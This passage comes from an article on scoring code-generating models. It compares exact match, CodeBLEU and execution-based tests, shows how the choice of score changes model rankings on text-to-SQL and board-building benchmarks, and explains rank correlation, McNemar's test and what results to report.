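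The size of the difference is still somewhat informative. Bi and colleagues tested about 30,000 candidate programs for three benchmarks and found that programs whose assembly differed more from the target generally passed less often.

On the same benchmarks, Echo produced 2.43 times as many exact matches as GPT-5.6 but passed the tests only 1.2 times as often. A working program from GPT-5.6 was therefore about half as likely to match as one from Echo, so GPT-5.6's match rate understates how much of its code worked. Echo searches for a match with up to about 200 model queries per function, while GPT-5.6 had one attempt and no compiler feedback.

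### Tasks with one permitted form

Exact match also works well when only one answer is acceptable. AI assistants use function calls to request actions from other software, and a call to cancel order 4471 must contain that number. *UniACE* (2026) requires function and parameter names, identification numbers, true-or-false values and whole numbers to match exactly. Separate calls may come in any order, since a request for the weather in London and Paris doesn't depend on which city comes first.

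If the reference is right, an order number that differs from it proves that the call is wrong. A difference in free text doesn't prove this, because a message or search phrase can have several good wordings. *PluginEval* (2026) therefore has a language model judge whether a call's arguments mean the same as those in a human-checked reference. The judge must not accept a call merely because it looks plausible, or add requirements of its own. A scorer can combine the two approaches by matching fixed values exactly and judging only the free text.

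An exact match shows only that the model made the expected call. Whether the other software will carry it out depends on that software and on whether the reference is correct.

### Memorised code

Researchers who want to know whether a model has copied code from its training data need to compare the text of its output with that data, because a program can pass every test without being a copy. An exact match is evidence of memorisation only if the passage is long and distinctive enough that the model is unlikely to have produced it independently.

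Short or tightly specified code can match without any copying. The put commands for the board tasks nearly always matched, even though the boards were randomly generated. A match on a 16-token gap is also weak evidence of copying, since the surrounding code often leaves few sensible ways to fill it.

A model may have memorised code even if its output doesn't match that code exactly, so Meeus and colleagues looked for functions with the same behaviour.

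### Code that is unsafe or expensive to run

Generated code can do damage even when most of it is right. Westenfelder and colleagues asked a small Llama model to delete all the empty folders in a directory. Its answer began with the reference command but then deleted `/dev/null`, a special file that many programs rely on, which corrupted the test container. Exact match would have rejected the command without running it. A similarity score might have been fairly high, since the answer contained the whole reference.

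If generated code exactly matches a reference that someone has already run safely, it is equally safe to run in the same environment. Code that doesn't match may still be safe and correct.

Execution is slower than matching, but it can still be quick and inexpensive enough to use. In *CloudEval-YAML*, the text and settings comparisons took 21.9 seconds for the whole dataset, while the tests took more than ten hours on one machine. With 64 machines and shared downloads, the tests took less than half an hour. The paper estimates that running them costs $0.71 to $5.51, depending on the number and type of machines. Preparing the tests and their environment can take far more work. The researchers spent over 1,200 hours creating the dataset, including its tests.

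When tests are slow, the scorer can use exact match as a first filter. It can mark a matching program as correct without running it, provided the reference has passed its tests and the normaliser never changes what a program does. This would avoid about half of the runs for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the gap-filling task. For GPT-4's configuration files, comparing the settings regardless of order would avoid about a fifth.

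If the remaining programs can't be run, the exact-match score is a lower bound on the share that are correct. This holds only if the references are correct, which can't be assumed given the errors found in SQL benchmarks. How far the true share lies above the bound depends on the task, so a scorer should run or inspect at least a sample of the mismatches before concluding from a low score that the code is poor.

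## How the choice of score changes the ranking of models

A score can underestimate every model and still rank them correctly if it underestimates them all to a similar degree. Exact match often underestimates some models much more than others because the match share, the fraction of correct programs that match the reference, can vary widely between models. Switching scores can therefore create a tie, change the gap between two models or reverse their order.

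Suppose model X solves 90% of a benchmark's tasks and model Y solves 30%. The table shows their exact-match scores for three invented pairs of match shares.

| Effect | Match share, X | Match share, Y | Exact match, X | Exact match, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie at the floor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Changed distance | 20% | 50% | 18% | 15% |
| Reversed order | 2% | 50% | 1.8% | 15% |

X solves three times as many tasks as Y, so Y scores higher on exact match when its match share is more than three times X's. In the last row, Y's match share is 25 times X's, so Y scores eight times as high on exact match despite being much the weaker model. In the middle row, X still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 60 points to 3, which could persuade someone to choose Y for its lower price.

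### A reversal in the board experiments

Kranti and colleagues' results for simple boards with human-written instructions contain both a tie and a complete reversal.

| Model | Exact match | CodeBLEU | Execution success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| CodeLlama | 0 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 ranks above Claude 3 by CodeBLEU, although it rebuilt 22 of the 130 boards and Claude 3 rebuilt 56. GPT-4's average CodeBLEU score of 1.00 is doubtful, but it would still rank first with a more plausible 0.96.

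No other part of the study has a complete reversal, but CodeBLEU is a poor guide to the order elsewhere too. Exact match is 0 for all three models in nine combinations of task and instructions, which give 27 pairwise comparisons. CodeBLEU agrees with execution success on the better model in 13 of these, only slightly more often than it disagrees (11), and the two CodeBLEU scores are equal in the other three. Some of the disagreements combine a tiny difference in CodeBLEU with a large difference in execution success. On regular boards of complex objects with template instructions, Claude 3 has a CodeBLEU score of 0.51 and GPT-4 has 0.49, yet GPT-4 rebuilt three times as many boards.

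### SDA-Trans and TransCoder

Liu, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Syntax and Domain Aware Model for Unsupervised Program Translation*, present SDA-Trans, a program translator trained on about 0.4 million functions, compared with 739 million for TransCoder. They also trained a second TransCoder on SDA-Trans's smaller dataset and adapted CodeT5, a general code model, with a few hundred pairs of translated functions. The table shows the results for translation from C++ to Java.

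| System | Exact match | BLEU | Passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDA-Trans | 15.6% | 77.7 | 66.3% |
| TransCoder, smaller dataset | 11.0% | 71.8 | 49.1% |
| CodeT5 | 5.2% | 60.6 | 19.9% |
| TransCoder, original | 3.1% | 85.4 | 70.0% |

The first three systems keep the same order under every score. The original TransCoder is last on exact match and first on BLEU and the tests, so here BLEU gives the same ranking as the tests.

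The reversal is less certain than it looks, because the researchers copied the original TransCoder's scores from its paper. When Yang and colleagues ran TransCoder on corrected data, 14.4% of its translations from C++ to Java matched the reference, which would put TransCoder almost level with SDA-Trans. Much of the reversal may therefore come from a difference in how the two teams compared programs. The scores are also based on different outputs. Exact match and BLEU use the single translation each model writes by always choosing the most likely next token, while the test results use a search that keeps five candidate translations.

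In the opposite direction, from Java to C++, TransCoder ranks above SDA-Trans on both scores, but the size of the gap differs. TransCoder scores 97.0 on BLEU and passes the tests 86.9% of the time, compared with 83.4 and 84.7% for SDA-Trans. Because the two scores have different units, the gaps are easier to compare as shares of the distance between TransCoder and CodeT5, which is last on both scores (72.4 and 25.2%). SDA-Trans covers 45% of the distance from CodeT5 to TransCoder on BLEU and 96% on tests. The smaller training set therefore appears to hurt performance far more when measured by BLEU than when measured by tests.

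### Trained and prompted systems on Spider

The ranking changes most clearly between systems trained on a benchmark's own examples and systems that only receive a prompt. *DIN-SQL* (2023) presents a prompted system that splits a question into steps, and compares it with earlier systems on Spider's hidden test questions. The paper gives both exact set match and execution accuracy for nine systems, five of which appear below. Dave and colleagues give the same figure for DIN-SQL's execution accuracy with GPT-4.

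| System | Trained on Spider? | Exact set match (place) | Execution accuracy (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL with GPT-4 | no | 60% (8) | 85.3% (1) |
| RESDSQL-3B | yes | 72% (4) | 79.9% (2) |
| DIN-SQL with Codex | no | 57% (9) | 78.2% (3) |
| Graphix-3B | yes | 74% (1) | 77.6% (4) |
| T5-3B | yes | 71.9% (5) | 75.1% (8) |

The two prompted systems rank first and third on execution accuracy but take the last two places on exact set match. At least 25.3% of the queries from DIN-SQL with GPT-4 returned the right result without matching the reference, compared with at least 3.6% for Graphix.

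Style may not explain the whole difference. Exact set match ignores constants, so a trained system that often gets a name or number wrong would rank lower on execution accuracy because of real errors in its queries.

Some researchers who build prompted systems leave exact match out. *SQLPrompt* (2023) gives as its reason that one question can have several correct queries.

### Why training on a benchmark favours matching

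Training on a benchmark teaches a model to give a higher probability to each token of the reference query for a question. A correct query that uses NOT IN where the reference uses EXCEPT counts as an error. Training therefore rewards the same thing as exact match, and the model learns the annotators' habits along with the task.

A model can also pick up the same habits from examples in its prompt, without any training. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models*, measured both effects on Spider's 1,034 development questions. In some runs they gave GPT-4 random examples from Spider's training set. In others, they had a model draft a query first, then picked examples whose questions resembled the new question and whose queries resembled the draft.

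| Model | Examples in the prompt | Exact set match | Execution accuracy | Match share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 3.1% | 13.0% | 24% |
| LLaMA-7B, trained on Spider | none | 63.9% | 66.7% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | none | 22.1% | 72.3% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | one, random | 41.7% | 77.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | five, random | 51.6% | 79.5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | five, similar | 71.9% | 82.4% | 87% |

Without examples, GPT-4 answers more questions correctly than the trained LLaMA-7B, but its exact-set-match score is only about a third of LLaMA-7B's. Five similar examples raise GPT-4's exact set match by 49.8 points and its execution accuracy by 10.1, putting it ahead on both scores. Because execution accuracy rises much less, most of the gain in exact set match must come from GPT-4 wording its queries more like the reference queries, rather than from answering more questions correctly.

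Adding one random example to GPT-3.5's prompt raised its exact set match from 34.6% to 45.9% but slightly lowered its execution accuracy, from 74.4% to 73.9%. A developer tuning the prompt by exact match would have kept this change even though it did not improve correctness.

The development-set results in *DIN-SQL* fit this pattern. Adding examples to GPT-4's prompt raised exact set match by 13.9 points and execution accuracy by 2.5. Splitting the question into steps then raised exact set match by 5.8 points and execution accuracy by 6.8, as one would expect from a change that mainly produces more correct queries.

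### Scoring the same outputs

A sound comparison applies every scorer to the same saved outputs from each model. Scores taken from different papers can reflect differences in prompts or scripts rather than in models. For GPT-4 without examples on Spider's development questions, *DIN-SQL* reports an exact set match of 40.4% and an execution accuracy of 64.9%, while Gao and colleagues report 22.1% and 72.3%. Each paper has the higher figure on one score, although the model and questions are nominally the same.

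Reporting both scores for the same outputs also lets a reader check whether they are compatible. *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings* reports that, with one prompt, Mistral-7B has an exact set match of 31.4% but an execution accuracy of only 0.2%. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5-7B has 37.9% and 90.4%. Wrong constants can make some matching queries fail, but they can't plausibly explain why nearly all of Mistral-7B's matching queries fail. A fault in extracting or running the queries is more likely, and until someone finds it, the 90-point difference in execution accuracy is weak evidence about how the two models compare.

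### Measuring agreement between rankings

Rank correlation summarises how far two scores agree on the order of models. Kendall's version compares the models two at a time. A pair agrees if both scores put the same model ahead, and disagrees if they don't:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

τ is 1 when two scores rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. In the board results for human-written instructions, CodeBLEU ranks all three pairs of models in the opposite order from execution success, so τ = (0 − 3)/3 = −1.

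Spearman's version uses the difference d between a model's places in the two rankings. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

CodeBLEU ranks GPT-4 first, CodeLlama second and Claude 3 third, and execution success reverses that order. The squared rank differences are 4, 0 and 4, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / (3 × 8) = −1. Exact match ties all three models, so its rank correlation with either score is undefined.

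Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a complete reversal would occur by chance one time in six. The rank correlation of −1 describes these results exactly, but it is weak evidence that CodeBLEU would reverse the ranking of other models.

For the nine Spider systems compared in *DIN-SQL*, the rank correlation (τ) between exact set match and execution accuracy is 0.06, which means almost no agreement. Without the two prompted systems, it is 0.62. The two scores give broadly similar rankings of the trained systems and differ mostly in where they place the prompted ones.

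Zhong and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree, between exact set match and test-suite accuracy for 21 earlier Spider systems. Test-suite accuracy is the share of queries that return the right results on many generated databases.

| Version of exact set match | Questions | τ | Pairs in the wrong order (of 210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join error repaired | all | 0.91 | about 9 |
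| Join error repaired | hard | 0.74 | about 27 |
| Official script | all | 0.40 | about 63 |

The last column follows from the formula if there are no ties. Repairing one error in the script therefore removed most of the disagreement. Two years later, however, *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) noted that the script still ignored join conditions. Two exact-set-match scores are comparable only if both teams used the same version of the script.

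An individual system's rank can change in an important way even when τ is high. Even with the repaired script, one of the better systems scored 8 points lower on exact set match than its test-suite accuracy of 61%, and it ranked behind five less accurate systems. τ also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between systems' scores, so papers should report the scores alongside it.

### Testing the difference between two models

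A small lead may be luck. When two models have attempted the same tasks, McNemar's test is a good way to check. It ignores the tasks that both solved or both failed and counts those that only one of them solved. If the models are equally good, each of these tasks is as likely to favour one as the other.

Suppose that only model X solves 12 boards and only model Y solves 4. The probability that 16 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4, in either direction, is 7.7%. X's lead of eight boards is therefore not strong evidence that it is better. In Python:

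```
from math import comb

def mcnemar(only_x, only_y):
    n = only_x + only_y
    top = max(only_x, only_y)
    tail = sum(comb(n, i) for i in range(top, n + 1))
    return min(1, 2 * tail / 2**n)
```

*EXECRETRIEVAL* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) applies this test to systems that search a collection of Python code for a function that fits a description. The collection contains a working function for each of 939 descriptions, along with up to four copies of it, each with one small error. A system succeeds if its top result passes the tests. Gemini Embedding 2 succeeded on 224 descriptions where Mistral Embed failed, and the reverse happened on 123. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would have a probability of less than 1 in 10 million.

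The split against the older Gemini Embedding 001 was 179 to 177, with a probability of 0.96. The two systems have almost the same score but differ on 356 descriptions. The older system leads by 6.6 points when a working function anywhere in the top three results counts as a success, and that lead is very unlikely to be luck. The number of attempts a score allows can therefore also change the ranking.

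The test needs results for each task, which Kranti and colleagues do not publish for their boards, but the totals limit what the probability could be. Claude 3 rebuilt 34 more boards than GPT-4 from human-written instructions for simple boards. The evidence for a real difference is weakest if the two models never rebuilt the same board. Even then, the split is 56 to 22 and the probability is about 0.0002, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. CodeLlama's lead over GPT-4 is about 14 boards, and its probability could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.09, depending on how many boards both models rebuilt.

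McNemar's test applies only to yes-or-no scores. For a graded score such as F1, a scorer can use the bootstrap, which draws a new set of tasks at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true difference. When many questions share a database, as in Spider's development set, which has 20 databases, drawing whole databases is safer than drawing individual questions, because a model can repeat the same mistake on every question about one database.

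Neither method can correct for an unsuitable score. With 1,000 tasks, the difference between the invented models with exact-match scores of 1.8% and 15% would easily be significant under McNemar's test, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the second model writes better code.

### What to report

A published comparison should include enough detail for someone else to reproduce the ranking:

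- **Tasks.** Give their number and the part of the benchmark they come from. DIN-SQL with GPT-4 has an execution accuracy of 74.2% on Spider's development questions and 85.3% on its test questions, although its exact set match is about 60% on both.
- **Exposure to the benchmark's style.** Say whether each model trained on the benchmark's examples or saw some in the prompt.
- **Normalisation.** List the rules, or name the formatting tool and its version.
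- **Harness and references.** Give the version of each and any corrections. Correcting the references in BIRD moved systems five places on average.
- **Credit rule.** Say what counts as one correct piece and what a program earns if it stops with an error. In *SQLMorph*, the rule for matching columns decided whether CHESS or DIN-SQL came first on the hardest questions.

A short report on two models might look like this, with invented numbers:

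| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Boards rebuilt exactly | 78 of 130 (60%) | 70 of 130 (54%) |
| Boards that only this model rebuilt | 12 | 4 |
| Average F1 over placed parts | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Exact match, raw text | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match, after formatting | 12 (9%) | 31 (24%) |
| Answers without usable code | 3 | 0 |

Each model generated one program per board at temperature 0, with five examples in the prompt and no training on the benchmark. For exact match, programs were compared after formatting with Black 25.1, with names unchanged. For execution, programs ran in version 1.2 of the simulator under Python 3.12, with a limit of 10 seconds. F1 requires the right cell, level, shape and colour, and programs that stop with an error score 0. McNemar's exact test on whether each board was rebuilt gave p = 0.08.

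Model X rebuilt more boards, but its lead could be due to chance. Model Y has the higher average F1 because its failed programs came closer to the target. Its correct programs also match the reference more often. Testing both models on more boards would help someone who needs finished boards choose between them.

The models' outputs are worth publishing too, because others can regrade them when a scorer turns out to be faulty. Zhong and colleagues were able to rank the 21 Spider systems with a repaired script because they had the systems' queries as well as their scores.
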